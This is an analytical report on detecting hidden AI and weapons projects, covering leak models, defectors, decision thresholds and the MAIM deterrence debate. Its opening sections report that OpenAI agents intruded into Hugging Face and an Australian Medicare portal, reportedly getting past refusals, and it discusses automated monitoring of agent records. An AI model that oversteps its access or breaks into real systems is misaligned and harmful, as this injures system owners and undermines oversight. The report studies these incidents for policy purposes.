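OpenAI later ran some of the agents' records through the automatic review system it uses to check agents in its commercial products. The system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew which records contained an attack, and it gave no false-alarm rate for ordinary records.

The comparison on 20 July is good evidence for sharing records. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face passwords and access keys, but did not know whether they were connected to the attack. Hugging Face knew which passwords and keys its attacker had taken, but not who the attacker was. Once the two companies spoke, they made the connection within a day.

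### The Medicare portal

The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test reached non-public files on a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The government did not notice. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company was then reviewing its models' past activity for misbehaviour.

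OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the agency that runs the site, and said it needed the time to check the facts. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI sent its message of 10 September to a public mailbox that staff looked at once a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency told the national cybersecurity centre five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 23 September, 97 days after the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

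The government may have had little to detect. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that its own code sent visitors to an address that asked for no password, so the agent's visit could have looked like any other. Albanese had said that the agent got around repeated refusals. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because neither side has released the agent's logs.

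In both cases, the AI company had kept the records that identified the source, and it had a reason to search them months later. An attacker who ran a model privately would have no duty or wish to tell the victim. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests, so old records may contain further cases.

### Less time to notice

Lohn judged in April 2026 that AI's boost to Chinese intrusions was still "more hypothetical than realized", and Mandiant's investigators saw few breaches in 2025 that resulted directly from AI. The Hugging Face attack, three months after Lohn's assessment, showed that agents could carry out a long intrusion against a real company with nobody directing them, but it was not evidence that a government or criminal group had used agents this way.

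Test results suggest that AI agents may reduce the preparation a cyberattack needs. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results from a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it tested skill and persistence but not the ability to stay hidden.

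Criminals are already leaving less time between a minor infection and a serious attack. One gang often breaks into a network and passes the access to another. Mandiant found that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mostly because the first gang now installs the second gang's tools in advance. Reviewing minor alerts each morning could once have stopped some of these attacks, but now the second gang is usually inside before anyone has read the alert. Hugging Face, which was attacked over a weekend, has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

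Speed can also make an attack easier to detect. The agents' work at Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events, and rapid activity across many targets helped Anthropic recognise the 2025 campaign. An attacker could avoid this by telling its agents to work slowly and use few accounts. This would take longer, but a state preparing for a war that may be years away can wait.

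## Defectors, whistleblowers and the size of a secret project

People who work on a secret project often know what it is for, so an insider's account can be very specific even when the physical signal is weak. Lewis and colleagues called this kind of intelligence work "low-tech" but "very high leverage".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees who might report a violation, and that people elsewhere in the supply chain could expose an undeclared data centre. Smaller projects have fewer potential whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using whistleblower programmes to find deliberately hidden sites.

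### A model of how secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small probability p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. If leaks are independent, the probability of at least one in t years is about

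1 − exp(−Npt)

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about four in a million. With that estimate, the chance of exposure over ten years is about 4% for 1,000 insiders (Npt = 0.04) and about 98% for 100,000. (Grimes's own formula uses 1 − (1 − p)^N instead of Np, which caps the rate at one leak a year and gives about 96% for 100,000 insiders.) The table also shows his highest estimate, 245 in a million.

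| People who know | Exposed within ten years, lowest p | Exposed within ten years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders. For the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he counted 6,700 people over 25 years, and for faulty forensic work at the FBI, 500 people over six years. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p. The first two cases gave almost the same figure, and the FBI case gave one about 60 times as high.

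### What critics objected

Grimes's estimate rests on only three cases, all of them secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so the sample may make leaks look more likely than they are. Counting an agency's whole staff as knowing the secret makes leaks look less likely. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the true p would be 100 times as high. Grimes acknowledged both problems and argued that his high staff counts probably outweigh the bias in the sample, but three cases are too few to show whether he is right.

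Hagen also rejects the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, described the National Security Agency's access to its network in 2006, and two of the agency's employees also spoke out before Snowden did. Little happened because they lacked the proof that Snowden later brought. Because Grimes measured the time until exposure, his p is the rate of leaks that people believe. That rate could be very different in a project where insiders can't copy documents.

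The model also had a mathematical error. As Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explains, the probability that a secret has already come out can't fall over time, but some of Grimes's curves did. When insiders died or left, his formula treated the number remaining as if it had been the number all along. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced this with a sum of the risk over each moment:

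1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

N(s) is the number of insiders at time s. In one of his examples, 5,000 people know a secret and half of those remaining leave every ten years. The original curve peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell, but the corrected curve climbs towards about 30%. His main conclusions did not change because they assumed a constant number of insiders. One reader objected in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* that the correction leaves only a standard formula with a probability plugged in. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula but kept the old value of p.

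The percentages in the table are therefore rough at best. The relationship between the number of insiders and the chance of a leak is more reliable. When that chance is low, halving the number of insiders roughly halves it, unless those who remain differ from the rest in how likely they are to talk. Robbins notes that the sample contains no conspiracies of 10 or 20 people, so the model is least tested on small projects, which sensors are also most likely to miss.

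### Four insiders whose accounts held up

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Leningrad laboratory in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Western agencies had suspected a Soviet biological programme but had largely missed Biopreparat's role and scale. British specialists questioned him for months and could compare his account with real buildings and equipment during the 1991 visits to Soviet institutes. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, confirmed much of it after he moved to the United States in 1992.

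Biopreparat had perhaps 30,000 employees and had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik left. Grimes's lowest p gives an 83% chance of exposure by then. Pasechnik's defection fits that estimate but only weakly supports the model, because many of those employees probably didn't know what their work was for. Similarly, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, but most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The secret reached the Soviet Union through spies, but Germany and Japan never learned it, so a leak to one government doesn't necessarily warn the others.

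Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly took about 60 photographs in an underground plant that extracted plutonium. He gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. American visitors in the 1960s had not found the plant, and most outsiders thought Israel had far fewer than the 100 to 200 weapons his figures implied. The newspaper had Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, question Vanunu, and showed the photographs to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. The photographs were good evidence that the plant existed, but the size of the arsenal was less certain because it was based on Vanunu's figures for how much plutonium the plant made. According to the newspaper, only about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees could enter the plant, so a site's total staff can be a large overestimate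 of the number of insiders.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq had by then admitted making biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. Iraqi officials, apparently worried about what Kamel would reveal, led UN inspectors to a chicken farm he owned. There the inspectors found more than half a million pages of documents, which the officials said Kamel had hidden. The documents also covered a rushed attempt in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. The inspectors could now use them to check both Kamel's statements and Iraq's.

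Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. American officials later cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons, but seldom mentioned this part of his testimony. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles, so he was probably telling the truth about this too.

The fourth case is the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, supervised the manufacture of centrifuge parts for Libya at a factory in Malaysia. He later said he had tipped off American intelligence about a shipment, and according to press reports, the CIA paid his family millions of dollars. British and American agencies already knew about Khan, but they needed proof of what he was selling and to whom. The cargo of the ship they diverted in 2003 confirmed the tip, and inspectors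 who entered Libya afterwards found the rest of the equipment and a bomb design.

If 50 people knew about the sales for 16 years, Grimes's lowest p gives only a 0.3% chance of exposure. But his model covers only people who leak on their own initiative, and intelligence agencies also recruit insiders. Small size therefore protects a project most while nobody is looking for it, and less than the table suggests once an agency knows whom to approach.

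### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had helped build trucks that produced biological agents. The Germans sent about 100 reports to the United States under his code name, Curveball, but did not let American intelligence question him directly. The one American official who met him before the war had doubts afterward.

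He said the trucks drove in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. Analysts assumed the wall was temporary or meant to deceive them. UN inspectors visited in February 2003 and found the wall in place and no sign of biological work. By then, the US government had used his story in its case for invading Iraq. Investigators later learned that he had been abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made up the story.

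Officials had also cited other sources for the claim, including an Iraqi defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. A second doubtful witness adds little, particularly if both want asylum and know what their listeners fear. Pasechnik and Vanunu also had their own motives, but outsiders could check what they said against buildings, photographs or other insiders' accounts. When Curveball's account failed such a check, analysts explained the failure away.

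### Getting insiders to talk

The project's leaders decide how many people know the secret, so outsiders can mainly try to raise p, the chance that each of those people reveals it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Governments can make those losses much larger. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison. Kamel was killed within days of returning to Iraq in 1996.

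A protected reporting channel makes reporting less risky. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% apparently had moral reasons for reporting, though often mixed with others. Only 13% reported anonymously, and 13% received death threats. Over time, they tended to turn to bodies more independent of their employers. These findings suggest that safety may matter more than money to many whistleblowers, but public lists favour people who gave their names and got attention. The lists also leave out everyone who stayed silent, some of whom might have spoken for a reward.

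*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would not pay penalties, so another government would have to fund the reward. The paper also proposes asylum for a whistleblower's family, whom the state could otherwise threaten. The prospect of asylum can also attract false stories, as Curveball's case shows. The American programme reduces the risk of false stories by paying only after investigators have proved a case.

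Inspectors can also approach insiders directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at a plant, and Scher would extend the practice to AI researchers, perhaps with an observer from the researcher's country to prevent misconduct. That observer might also frighten the researcher into silence. In Iraq, the UN gave inspectors the right to interview people without officials present. On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported that only 10 of the 38 people asked had agreed on the inspectors' terms.

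Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way. An employee who would otherwise have kept quiet about a violation must then lie, refuse to sign or report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, partly because they can test many different claims. However, the Iraqi interviews show that a legal right to question people may produce little information.

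### The law for AI employees in late 2026

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law offered them little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

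The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly close this gap. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law, weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November.

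California's SB 53 has protected some safety staff at the largest AI developers since January 2026, but retaliation is still hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job that month, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

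American employment law would do little to protect an engineer in another government's secret project, who would face prison and not just dismissal. Asylum or a secure way to contact a foreign agency would help more.

### When AI systems do the work

Some AI research already needs few people and little equipment. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A team of 20 working for two years would have between a 0.02% and a 1% chance of exposure, based on Grimes's lowest and highest estimates of the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year.

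Monitors could instead watch the researchers, since Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. He guesses that a legal ban would cut this research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That would leave fewer people to watch, but those who carried on would probably be the most committed and the least likely to talk.

Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If they replaced 900 of a project's 1,000 staff, the ten-year chance of exposure at the lowest p would fall from about 4% to 0.4%. Scher also considers AI systems much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. A large project would still need people to supply, guard and repair its data centres, though these workers might know less about what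 the computers were doing.

Intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people, which is an advantage for monitors. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would work only if the copies used in a secret project still refused such work, and a government with enough chips could train a model that didn't.

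## Acting on uncertain warnings

Evidence from sensors, records and informants can make a secret project seem more or less likely, but it rarely proves whether one exists. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and that depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false warning or ignoring a true one.

### When acting pays

Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Acting against a harmless target costs C_false, and failing to stop a real attack costs C_missed. If officials act, their expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. If they do nothing, it is p × C_missed. Acting is better when

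(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_false/(C_false + C_missed)

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The flagged building in the earlier example had a 0.94% chance of being the secret site, just below the threshold. A second independent indicator raised that chance to 47%, far above it.

Searching the wrong factory does fairly little harm, but bombing one in another country could start a war. Suppose a false alarm that causes no war does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 99. In the table, C_false, the harm from a false alarm, also includes the risk of war.

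| Chance that wrongful action starts a war | Threshold if the war is as bad as the missed attack | Threshold if the war is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 34% | 83% |

Even these thresholds are too low if action against a real threat can also fail or start a war. Suppose acting has an expected cost K whether or not the suspicion is right, and stops a real attack with probability s. It then pays only when

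p > K/(s × C_missed)

If acting has a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as the missed attack, K is 10.9. If the action works half the time, the threshold for acting is then 22%. With the same 10% chance of a war ten times as bad, K is 100, more than the 99 units the action could save, so acting would be a mistake even if officials were certain of the threat.

Cheap, reversible steps, such as questioning a DNA customer, therefore need much less evidence than drastic ones.

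The rule is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. Anyone who counts a missed attack as a million times worse than a false alarm can use it to justify acting on almost any suspicion. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. A 1% chance is enough reason to question the scientists, but not to start a war.

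### Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and several allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. The group found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological programme after 1996.

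Some of the evidence was invented, including Curveball's story, but much of it was real and had an innocent explanation. For example, Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy pointed out that the tubes matched those in a rocket Iraq already made. If a country building rockets is at least as likely to order such tubes as one building centrifuges, the order has a likelihood ratio of 1 or less and is no evidence of a nuclear programme.

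Satellite images from 2002 showed more tanker trucks around Iraqi ammunition depots, and analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. But the United States had begun photographing those depots more often, which could explain why analysts saw more trucks. Iraq had also kept poor records of what it destroyed in 1991, so inspectors could not account for all of its weapons material, and governments treated what was missing as hidden.

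Three official inquiries examined how the judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction went wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main findings. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had the weapons and read ambiguous evidence as proof. They had also based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion requires three independent judgements to be right, and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is only about 51% likely.

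In 2004, a British review led by Lord Butler found that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was. In 2005, a US presidential commission said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about those weapons and found that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have them. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

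The analysts had some reason to be suspicious at first, since they had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. But a high starting probability is hard to shift. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in the months before the 2003 war and found no stockpiles. Suppose an official had been 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them. After the inspectors found nothing, the official should still have been 82% sure.

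The decision also depended on the harm a mistaken invasion would do and on the time available. The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. John Chilcot's British inquiry concluded in 2016 that Iraq had posed no imminent threat and that governments had not exhausted the peaceful options. Because C_false was high and the lead time was long, continuing the inspections was the better choice even for someone who believed the intelligence. Some officials also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons, so better intelligence might not have prevented the war.

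### The proposal to deter by sabotage

AI could put governments in a similar position. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might dominate the others or lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

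Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on a rival, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power of its data centres. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and threats against other targets would come last.

The main activity that "Superintelligence Strategy" seeks to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

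The scheme requires each side to see what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they could.

He first argues that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior US officials said they were surprised. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

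Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to recognise it and respond. Each side would know this and might attack early for fear of being too late. He expects development to be spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, which would strain the resources of intelligence agencies.

His last objection is that spying can itself cause escalation. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information about its own progress.

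### Other objections and the reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that it falls short mainly because it lacks a clear red line that a rival can monitor. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model can also gain abilities after training, when developers connect it to new tools.

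MIRI also finds Hendrycks and colleagues' argument circular. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it can't detect without inspections.

Even a state with complete knowledge of a rival's AI project might not be able to stop it. If sabotage corrupts a training run, developers can restart it from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that hopes to dominate the world may accept the delay.

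An attacker must also consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, cite a 2018 US policy document suggesting that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

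Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections, recursive AI development takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line can work without being precise. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid. Talks and inspections could make the lines clearer over time.

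### Which objections depend on detection

| Objection | Would better detection answer it? |
|---|---|
| Chips and buildings are poor proxies | Yes, if monitors can see what the chips compute |
| A breakthrough could be too fast | Only if recognition and response are faster |
| Development is spread over many sites | Partly, though each site adds work |
| Spying causes escalation | No, but inspections by agreement could replace some of it |
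| Threats need the inspections they are meant to obtain | Yes, if states agree on inspections first |
| Sabotage only delays a project | No |
| Sabotage could start a war | No, though it would prevent some mistaken attacks |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race would be dangerous without their scheme, but this doesn't show that the scheme would work. Their comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a data centre looks much the same whether people or AI systems direct the research inside it. The vague American nuclear threat could also deter China from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

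A recursion that takes a year would leave more time for detection than one that takes weeks, but the extra time helps only if observers understand what they see. OpenAI's staff saw their own agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and misjudged it. A foreign intelligence agency would probably do worse at interpreting similar evidence.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from that test on paper filters, but some senior US officials still did not believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence.

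The risk of war would remain even with perfect detection, because it is part of K in the formula above. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, so s would be low as well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but think either might risk it if a recursion were plainly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

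MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Monitors could detect such violations much more easily, though only at larger sites, since satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts. But the ban would also stop much harmless and useful work.

### The price of watching everyone

Another response to uncertain warnings is to monitor people more closely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea to an extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a population of eight billion, and even a few successes could ruin civilisation. Bostrom argues that preventing this would require extremely effective policing, probably with near-total surveillance,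 and a way to make every country take part.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and alerts human monitors, who can send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global economic output. He doesn't claim that an invention dangerous enough to justify such a system is certain to appear, and he acknowledges that the system could help a tyrant.

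False alarms would be a serious problem. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless person in 10,000 each day, monitors would have 800,000 recordings to check. At five minutes each, this would take about 8,300 people working eight-hour days, which is affordable. But if the monitors wrongly referred one in 1,000 of these cases to the police, officers would visit 800 innocent people a day, or nearly 300,000 a year.

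Bostrom's system would harm privacy even if it made no errors, because people behave differently when they know someone may be watching. Whoever controlled the recordings could also use them against political opponents, journalists or dissidents. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a worldwide totalitarian government would itself be a catastrophe and that better surveillance could help one last, so the system might replace one disaster with another that is harder to end.

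Monitoring everyone might also fail to prevent an attack. A single country that refused to join could shelter attackers, and the officials who run the system might exempt themselves. Experience with bulk monitoring is also discouraging. In 2014 a US government oversight board reviewed the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board did find value in a programme that targeted specific foreigners abroad. These findings are reasonable evidence for narrower monitoring of terrorism, but they don't address Bostrom's hypothetical, in which nobody knows whom to target.

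Monitoring scarce inputs is less intrusive than monitoring the whole population, because it covers only the few thousand buyers of a dangerous item. DNA screening and chip registers work this way. Monitors can also limit what they learn. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the site is obeying the rules. This would protect commercial secrets if both sides could trust the inspector. Monitoring inputs fails when they become common, as in Bostrom's example.

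### When resilience is the better purchase

Detection prevents harm only if it finds the project in time. Resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover, reduces the harm from projects that nobody finds. Suppose there are n attempts, monitors stop a share d of them, and each of the rest would do damage D, of which preparations prevent a share r. The expected loss is

n × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × D

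If monitors stop only 10% of attempts, raising this to 20% cuts the expected loss by 11%. If they already stop 90%, raising this to 95% halves it. Resilience measures that prevent 30% of the damage from successful attempts cut the expected loss by 30% in both cases. Spending therefore tends to achieve more on detection where detection is already good, and more on resilience where detection is poor and likely to stay that way.

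Resilience also gives leaders more time. If preparations reduce the harm from a missed attack from 99 units to 9.9, the probability of attack that justifies acting rises from 1% to about 9%, so leaders can wait for better evidence before they risk a mistaken attack.

Ventilation, air filters and good masks work against many airborne germs, even if nobody predicted which one would appear or knows who released it. They also reduce ordinary illness, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Engineers missed the preparations for the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power companies, but they restored supply within hours because they could drive to substations and close the switches by hand. Nuclear weapons are different because no affordable preparation would make a city resilient to a direct hit, and bomb material is comparatively easy to monitor.

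Several researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, recommend resilience for AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening the AI industry and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

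Mazarr proposes that China and the United States promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but prepare to withstand an attack anyway. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment would give one side complete control. If he is wrong, these preparations might not be enough, because a rival that suddenly gained an overwhelming lead could defeat defences that no one had thought to improve.

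His plan also makes detection harder. He would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry to protect them, while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side would see less of the other and might assume the worst. Spare equipment, backup power and stronger network security would protect a declared site without hiding it from inspectors.
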